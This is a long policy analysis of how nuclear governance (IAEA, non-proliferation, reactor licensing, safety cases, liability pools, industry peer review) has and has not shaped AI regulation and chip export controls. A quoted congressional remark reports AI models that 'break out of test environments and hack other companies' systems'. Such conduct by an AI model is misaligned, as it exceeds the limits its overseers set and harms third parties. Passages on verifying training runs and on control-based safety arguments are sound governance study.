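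Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country could use a veto to escape punishment, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

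In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports two accounts of why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, who match different kinds of AI to different precedents, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

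President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker body in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, but it does not own the mines or run the plants. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, thinks Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. In her account, governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

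The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA its most important work. Countries that had not tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

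Inspections work like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts by weighing and sampling the material and by using seals and cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though alliances and cost also held the number down. The inspections have had serious failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it. North Korea left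 the agency in 1994 and later built a bomb. According to Quartz, by 2019 the agency's director general was saying that it had trouble keeping up with inspections, partly because of budget cuts.

### What scholars do with the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. She searched two databases of academic literature, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, made recommendations, and engaged with an actual nuclear case or theory. She left out works that only argued for extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

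She sorted the works into four problem areas. One is the early history of the technology, including whether secrecy can buy time. Toby Ord thinks it cannot, because Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. In his view, companies should therefore not count on a long lead in which to finish their safety research. Another area is international security, where researchers adapt ideas such as deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from seizing a decisive lead because each could sabotage the other's data centres.

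The works on international institutions often discuss the IAEA, usually with reservations: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. Röhrlich thinks this last contrast is too simple, since the shock of Hiroshima did not by itself convince leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The remaining works cover domestic safety regulation, including nuclear power licensing and accident liability.

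Hatz's main finding is that scholars use the nuclear analogy for several purposes besides copying an institution. They draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry between states, warnings about what will not work, and a precedent for bold ideas. The Baruch Plan is a warning because it failed, and a precedent because it shows that a great power once seriously offered to hand a decisive technology to an international body.

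The finding describes well how these scholars argue, but it is weaker evidence that the analogy is useful. Hatz selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so scholars who looked for lessons and found none worth reporting are probably missing. She also counts it as a valuable lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, which makes it hard for the analogy to fail. All of this learning is by scholars, whereas the EU's AI Act, as Hatz notes, drew on product safety law.

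### An IAEA for AI

At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Sam Altman named the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two colleagues wrote that "something like an IAEA" would eventually be necessary for AI far more capable than people. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, restrict how companies released them and require audits. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this practical. They also suggested that the body could back an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities grow each year.

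The statement fails the performance test because it does not discuss how well the IAEA has worked. Its proposal would also have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. OpenAI compared the risks of existing AI systems to those of other internet technologies and wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold, though it suggested that companies could begin voluntarily with parts of what the proposed agency might one day require. This is best classed as emulation, since OpenAI borrowed the name and general functions of a respected agency.

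The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He appointed an advisory body, which decided in September 2024 not to recommend an agency yet. It thought an agency with powers to monitor and verify might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. In the meantime it proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

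Governments created both the panel and the dialogue, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes their first results. The panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. All 193 member states could take part in the dialogue in Geneva that month, but its mandate covers only one more session. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect anything, so the arrangement is much closer to the UN's climate science panel than to the IAEA.

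People have nevertheless kept proposing an agency. Altman did so again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Independent on Saturday, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). In September, 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That month, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, said in an interview that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

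The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, among other technologies, because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This is historically doubtful, because nuclear liability law generally holds a plant's operator liable rather than the company that built the reactor. He cited nuclear power to strengthen a demand for accountability that he could have made without it.

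The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, does not want its model extended to AI. He told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of "AI governance" (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He thought it almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States at once, and preferred to get minimum guarantees by working with leading companies. Grossi knows better than most what inspectors can do, but Argentina had nominated him for UN secretary-general, which gave him good reason not to propose inspecting countries that could veto his appointment. The Russian scholar Vadim Kozyulin also thought an IAEA for AI unlikely, because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

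The more immediate obstacle is that the countries that matter most have not agreed to it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. Brookings (2026) observed in March that Washington might support voluntary cooperation but opposed formal global structures. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so an agency without those two countries would leave about 90% of that computing power unmonitored.

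China and the United States have instead each been assembling partners of their own. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a forum for sharing innovation. The American initiative, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by the summer and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither is an inspection body. The countries behind the September call may have learned a lesson that the great powers are keeping them from applying, but asking others to "consider" a new body commits a government to very little, so the call is only weak evidence that they have learned it.

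### Uranium and chips

Nuclear controls depend on a physical bottleneck. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but nobody can build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are difficult to make. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing hardware could be a similar bottleneck for AI, because advanced chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

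California's frontier AI law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Averaging 40% of that speed, it would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so reaching the law's threshold in that time would take roughly 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw something like 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

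| Property | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive; dust samples can reveal enrichment | No radiation; a large data centre is conspicuous, but a crate of chips looks like other electronics |
| Concentration of supply | Many countries mine it, but few enrich it | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells |
| Durability | Highly enriched uranium stays usable in weapons indefinitely | Newer chips overtake them within a few years |
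| Substitutes | Plutonium, which itself comes from uranium in reactors | Larger numbers of weaker chips, Chinese chips, or chips rented abroad |
| Civilian and military use | Most reactors use uranium enriched to under 5%; weapons typically use about 90% | The same chip can serve either |

In some ways, chips are easier to control than enriched uranium. Their supply is more concentrated, and their useful life is short, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years, whereas a stolen stock of enriched uranium would remain dangerous for generations.

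But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, while developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If they cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a model that took 29,000 chips to train would take about 3,200 two years later. A threshold that covers only the largest companies today would by then miss many capable models, unless regulators kept lowering it.

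The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest after training. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy and run on far fewer chips than training required. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that uranium has no parallel to this, and that published or stolen weights could undermine controls on hardware. They also accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium. They mainly take from nuclear policy the idea of controlling an input, rather than the particular rules for uranium.

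The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was less clear than the last row of the table suggests. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where that line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. Uranium enriched to 60%, for instance, is below the usual level for weapons but far above what a power station needs. AI negotiators would face a somewhat similar problem, but from a worse starting position.

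### Where the chip controls came from

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. Among AI policies already adopted, these rules are the strongest candidate for a lesson drawn from nuclear arms control because, like nuclear controls, they restricted a scarce physical input to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

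The officials who designed the controls described them differently. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department said China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and monitor its citizens. In the official reasoning, nuclear weapons were therefore something China might design on a supercomputer, not a model for the policy.

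The United States had also used these tools before. During the Cold War it and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Computers were on the industrial list. In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and limited the speed of the computers that each could buy. In 2015 the government stopped Intel from supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer that it linked to nuclear weapons research. The 2022 rule extended this practice and again used technical thresholds for performance.

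The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines denial with inspections and a promise of peaceful technology, while the 2022 rule offered China neither inspections nor peaceful technology. One could still call the distinction artificial, because export controls on computers and on nuclear materials grew up together, and nuclear suppliers also work from lists of sensitive goods. But the rule came out more than a year before Sastry and colleagues published their comparison with uranium. Some researchers had argued for controlling chips earlier, including Saif Khan, who later worked in the Biden White House, but his argument was about preserving the lead of the United States and its allies.

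The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chip exports came closest to a nuclear bargain. It gave close allies nearly free access to AI chips, capped sales to most other countries, and allowed larger sales to data centre operators that met security requirements. Cullen O'Keefe had proposed something similar in 2024 under the name "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. His plan asked participating countries to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to countries outside the group. But the January rule had no comparable commitment to regulate AI at home, and its tiers look more like those of 1995. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

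In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Countries also sell nuclear fuel to one another, but normally on the condition that inspectors can track it. If the US government had thought of chips as similar to uranium, it would have asked for inspections before asking for a share of the revenue.

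The newest rule also has no nuclear counterpart. Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nobody can use uranium remotely, so the drafters could not have got this provision from nuclear policy. They were correcting a gap in the chip controls, which is instrumental learning from AI policy itself.

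Officials also used export controls for a purpose that had little to do with chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relied on this existing power to make Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026. This is a case of inheritance, as the chip controls mostly are. Rivalry with China motivated the chip controls, and their method came from decades of restricting computer exports. The comparison with uranium mainly helped outside researchers explain the policy and propose extensions to it.

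### Could anyone check?

An international agreement on AI would be worth little if countries could cheat undetected. In 2023, Mauricio Baker examined the record of nuclear verification. He thinks verifying an AI agreement could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance.

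Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that they came from a permitted training run. The sample would not have to be large. If 1% of a company's chips were doing forbidden work, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

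This works only for chips that inspectors know about, a limit that inspectors in Iraq also faced before 1991. The obvious remedy is to register each chip as it leaves the factory, which is easier when one company makes most of them. But millions of chips already in use were never registered, and US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling controlled chips to China.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors, say AI is in a "dead zone". Its military and civilian versions are often identical, and countries use it throughout their economies, so inspectors with enough access to verify compliance would also learn a country's military and commercial secrets. Nuclear facilities are easier to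 inspect because they are visible and separate from most of the economy.

Nuclear arms negotiators have had to deal with banned weapons that resembled permitted ones. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage was very similar. American inspectors were therefore stationed at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk and could scan large containers leaving it. Alan Hickey draws on this treaty to argue that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe similarly propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks. They think companies would join to keep access to lucrative markets.

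Secrecy is the harder problem. Nuclear scientists have worked on instruments that would show whether an object is a warhead with a green or red light, without revealing its design. A similar instrument for AI might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without exposing the model or its data. That would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection to a limit on large training runs. It would help much less in checking a rule on how an army uses a finished model, which may run on a modest number of ordinary servers.

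Both sides could therefore be right about different agreements. Baker's case is strongest for a cap on the size of training runs, and the dead zone is an obstacle to controlling how people use AI after it is trained.

Interest in verification grew in 2026. In July, Fortune reported on a letter calling for tools that could show whether an AI slowdown was happening, and noted that some experts favoured a deal like those used for nuclear arms control. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises starting the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely, and proposes exchanges between verification experts. The history of nuclear testing supports that advice. An international group of seismologists began designing a monitoring network in 1976, and had tested much of it by the time governments concluded a comprehensive test ban twenty years later. The treaty has not entered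 into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

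## Did nuclear power regulation shape safety rules for AI companies?

Under an international agreement on AI, each government would still supervise the companies on its own territory, and nuclear power is also a precedent for that. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant submits a design and an analysis of what could go wrong, and the agency's engineers question both, often for years. Members of the public can ask for a hearing. Once the reactor is running, the operator needs permission for important changes, and the NRC can order the operator to shut the reactor down.

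No American law gives the government this kind of control over AI models, but several bills would come close. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would examine models | What a company would need before release |
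|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government standards; the commerce secretary could block release |

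The MONITOR Act looks like reactor licensing, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators look like the inspectors the NRC keeps at every plant. These similarities don't show whether anyone took the ideas from nuclear power, and the answer differs for each part of the nuclear system.

### Promoting and policing

Congress rarely writes a new law for a new technology, as Kreps observes in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024). It made an exception for atomic weapons because no existing law fitted them, and in 1946 it created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for both helping the new industry grow and keeping it safe.

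The two jobs conflicted. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts testified that they doubted the commission's rules for emergency cooling, which should stop the fuel from melting if a reactor loses its water. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to protect the industry. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because of its weak regulation and partly because President Nixon wanted an agency devoted to energy supply after the 1973 oil embargo. The NRC took over safety, and research and promotion went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

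All three AI bills would again combine the two jobs in one department. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to promote exports of American AI. The sponsors probably chose it because it has decades of experience with export controls and already employs the government's main AI evaluators.

Those evaluators may not be very independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at their centre, officially an independent division of the department, were informally reporting to a White House office. They also have little money. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the centre's appropriation was $15 million, and the House draft of June 2026 would have raised it to $100 million a year. The NRC spends more than $900 million a year and recovers most of it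 in fees from the companies it regulates.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give information about their systems to a new programme in the Department of Energy before deploying them, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains. The department has a great deal of experience with secret and dangerous technology, but it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power.

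The lesson of 1974, when Congress separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion, has therefore not carried over to AI. The evaluation centre was already part of a department when the sponsors wrote the three bills, and nothing in their public explanations suggests that they considered a similar separation and rejected it. The separation has also weakened in nuclear regulation. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review, and that June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson.

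### Inspectors who stay

Until the late 1970s the NRC's inspectors worked from regional offices and spent much of each visit reading the operator's records. The agency then began stationing inspectors at the plants, where they could watch the daily work. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, it extended the programme to every plant. Most plants now have at least two resident inspectors, who can go almost anywhere on site unannounced. The NRC normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

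A separate regulator with inspectors on site can still fail to catch serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had seen some of the symptoms without realising what they meant. The NRC had also let the plant postpone an inspection that would have found the damage earlier, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company expense.

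The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Its sponsors have not publicly credited nuclear power with the idea, and the announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention it. Jacobs cited the conduct of AI companies, whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent AI incidents and expert warnings. This is only modest evidence against a nuclear origin, because a press release may leave out ideas that influenced the bill.

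In the summer of 2026, Jacobs and Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Department of Energy's laboratories test advanced AI models for nuclear dangers, such as giving instructions that help somebody build a weapon. The bill addresses nuclear technology as a hazard rather than using nuclear regulation as a model for AI rules. One of Maloy's aides told the Deseret News that such testing was "not putting guardrails on" AI and that guardrails were a discussion for later, as reported in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026).

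One policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which has no named author, calls for federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, "modeled on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants". It also proposes ranking AI hazards the way the Department of Energy ranks nuclear ones. The department sorts its own nuclear facilities into three categories by whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, across the site or only close to the accident, and requires more safeguards for the higher categories.

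The framework calls these "proven tools" but offers no evidence of how well they have worked. It doesn't discuss Davis-Besse, or the practice of rotating inspectors before they become too friendly with the people they inspect. The borrowing is therefore emulation, and nuclear power is one of several models, along with banking, biosafety levels and the Pentagon's practice of keeping its own staff in weapons factories.

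Banking may be a more important source than nuclear power for the idea of stationing government staff at AI companies. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a permanent oversight team for each large developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks. A bank is closer to an AI company than a reactor is, because a bank's riskiest decisions also happen in software and meetings. Federal inspectors have also worked full time in American slaughterhouses since 1906. With so many older examples, the presence of government staff on site is very weak evidence of where a proposal came from. A rule that evaluators had to leave after a fixed number of years would be better evidence of its source.

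### Making the operator prove it

Britain began licensing commercial reactors under a 1959 law, two years after a fire at the Windscale plutonium works spread radioactive material across the countryside. British regulators prescribe fewer technical details than American ones and leave more to the operator. The operator must produce a "safety case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a particular use, and keep it up to date for as long as the plant exists. The regulator examines the safety case and can refuse permission to go ahead.

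In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Britain's safety regulator tried to define "safe enough". It suggested that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from any large industrial plant, or 1 in 100,000 from a new nuclear power station. Most people would accept a risk below about 1 in a million without much thought. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further improvements would cost grossly more than they were worth.

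The NRC relies more on detailed technical rules, but in 1986 it adopted a similar goal that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the plant could add at most about a 1 in 2 million chance.

AI researchers openly borrowed the safety case. When Marie Buhl and colleagues recommended it for frontier AI in 2024, they noted that it was already common in aviation and nuclear power. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted to behave well although it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

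Britain's AI Security Institute then helped to write a template for an inability argument, which starts from the claim that a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model might help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them or adds little to what the attacker could already do. The template uses a notation of claims, arguments and evidence that Adelard, a London consultancy, had developed for older safety-critical systems.

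AI companies have taken up safety cases too. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in October 2024, it said that safety cases in "high-reliability industries" had inspired the way it documented its decisions. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has promised a safety case review before releasing a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels.

The safety case is the best-documented method that AI safety has taken from nuclear regulation, though it reached AI through engineers who also worked on aircraft, railways and oil platforms. The template passes the design test because people thinking only about AI would be unlikely to have invented Adelard's notation. Writing it also required working out which parts of the method suited a language model, so it counts as instrumental learning. A company that only adopts the term "safety case" is closer to emulation.

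Safety rules for AI companies lack the numerical risk estimates used in nuclear regulation. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, then check the estimate against thousands of reactor-years of operation. Nobody has comparable data on the chance that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore advised companies to define acceptable levels of risk but to base most of their decisions on a model's capabilities, which are easier to measure.

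AI safety cases also usually lack an outside judge. The company normally writes its own case and then decides whether it is good enough. This can turn out badly, as it did in British military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had left many hazards unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. An AI company with a launch date has an even stronger reason to assume its system is safe.

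State laws do not provide for anyone to judge the safety frameworks that developers publish, and, as ARI points out, they do not guarantee that those frameworks are adequate. The laws also seem to owe little to nuclear power. The expert report that prepared the way for California's law took its historical examples mainly from the internet and from tobacco and oil companies. It mentioned nuclear weapons to argue that people can know one would do enormous harm without seeing it explode.

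The federal bills differ on who bears the burden of proof. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, which is close to the principle behind a safety case. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an emergency order against a model, but the commerce secretary would have to justify it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). By contrast, a reactor's owner has to persuade the regulator before starting up.

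### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no accident record to base prices on. American insurers together offered $60 million of cover per plant, but a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act that year to close some of the gap. The operator bought the private insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped everyone's total liability at the combined $560 million.

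In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool. Each plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the system can pay roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In return for the cap, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence.

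Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. Any such estimate depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened in the United States. The largest claims so far, after Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, well within the limit of the private insurance.

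Cristian Trout proposed a version for AI in 2024, in one of the papers that Hatz reviewed. Frontier developers would be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes whether or not they had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout also examined how nuclear insurers had behaved and concluded that AI insurers would probably monitor their customers, advise them on safety and press for stricter rules. His paper therefore meets the performance test and is a real attempt at lesson-drawing.

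Legislators have not followed the Price–Anderson Act, which made claims easier to bring but also limited them. In Congress, each side has proposed only the part it prefers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but Hashim and colleagues mention no cap or insurance pool. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional uses of AI if they published certain information about their models.

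The nuclear bargain may also suit AI less well than Trout hopes. Congress capped liability because companies would not build reactors otherwise, but AI companies have built their models without a cap, so the public would gain less by granting one. The case for compulsory insurance is stronger, since a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns.

### Operators who graded one another

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

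After the Three Mile Island accident, other electricity companies realised that one badly run plant could turn the country against all of them, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Operators also have a financial reason to care how well the others run their reactors, because they all contribute to the Price–Anderson pool.

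American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, and owners were learning to run their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, showed how much it depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. Its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

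Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI Act by saying "No industry gets to police itself". Nuclear operators do police one another, but under a regulator that can close their plants. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and allied groups similarly told Senate leaders that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules", citing experience with technology companies rather than reactors.

The nearest AI equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Kreps says its purpose is to develop norms for responsible development and support research on AI risk. It does not inspect or grade its members. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to INPO's practice when each tested the other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, including unflattering ones. But this was a single exercise, the companies arranged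 it themselves, and neither presented it as a lesson from nuclear power.

INPO's history has therefore had no visible influence on AI companies, and most of the conditions that made INPO work are absent from the AI industry. Electricity companies in the 1980s seldom competed for customers, so they could show one another their weaknesses with little risk. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival's inspector would see valuable secrets. Like the electricity companies, they fear that one company's disaster would lead to regulation of them all, so government evaluators or a neutral inspection body might appeal to them more than visits from competitors.

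### Licensing without a licence

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation. The executive order of 2 June 2026 made testing voluntary and ruled out licences, but within weeks officials were stopping and delaying models. ARI says the administration is now "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers who need the government's consent to release a model effectively need a licence, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalising the administration's current practice.

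Outside safety auditing continues to grow. The White House task force on AI has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. This resembles financial auditing more than nuclear regulation, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests that lawmakers also have finance in mind, because a clause in the FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog check each year whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

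The de facto system for AI companies is also inherited, since it rests on export controls and other existing powers, but none of it came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A reactor's owner, like a drug company, knows the rules in advance and can challenge the agency's decisions in court. LawAI, a legal research group, complained that the government had instead improvised with powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and had given the affected company no due process.

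Some of the bills try to correct it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could have restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through the emergency orders the act created. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. These provisions draw on lessons from the summer of 2026, and the case for them doesn't depend on anything learned from Three Mile Island.

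### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing draw a different lesson from nuclear power. They think safety rules made reactors, a clean source of energy, too expensive to build. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the caution that held back nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime" and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths.

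American companies cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, and only two of the reactors they ordered after 1978 have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. This decline may have caused deaths, since coal plants often supplied the power instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so a larger industry might have prevented more.

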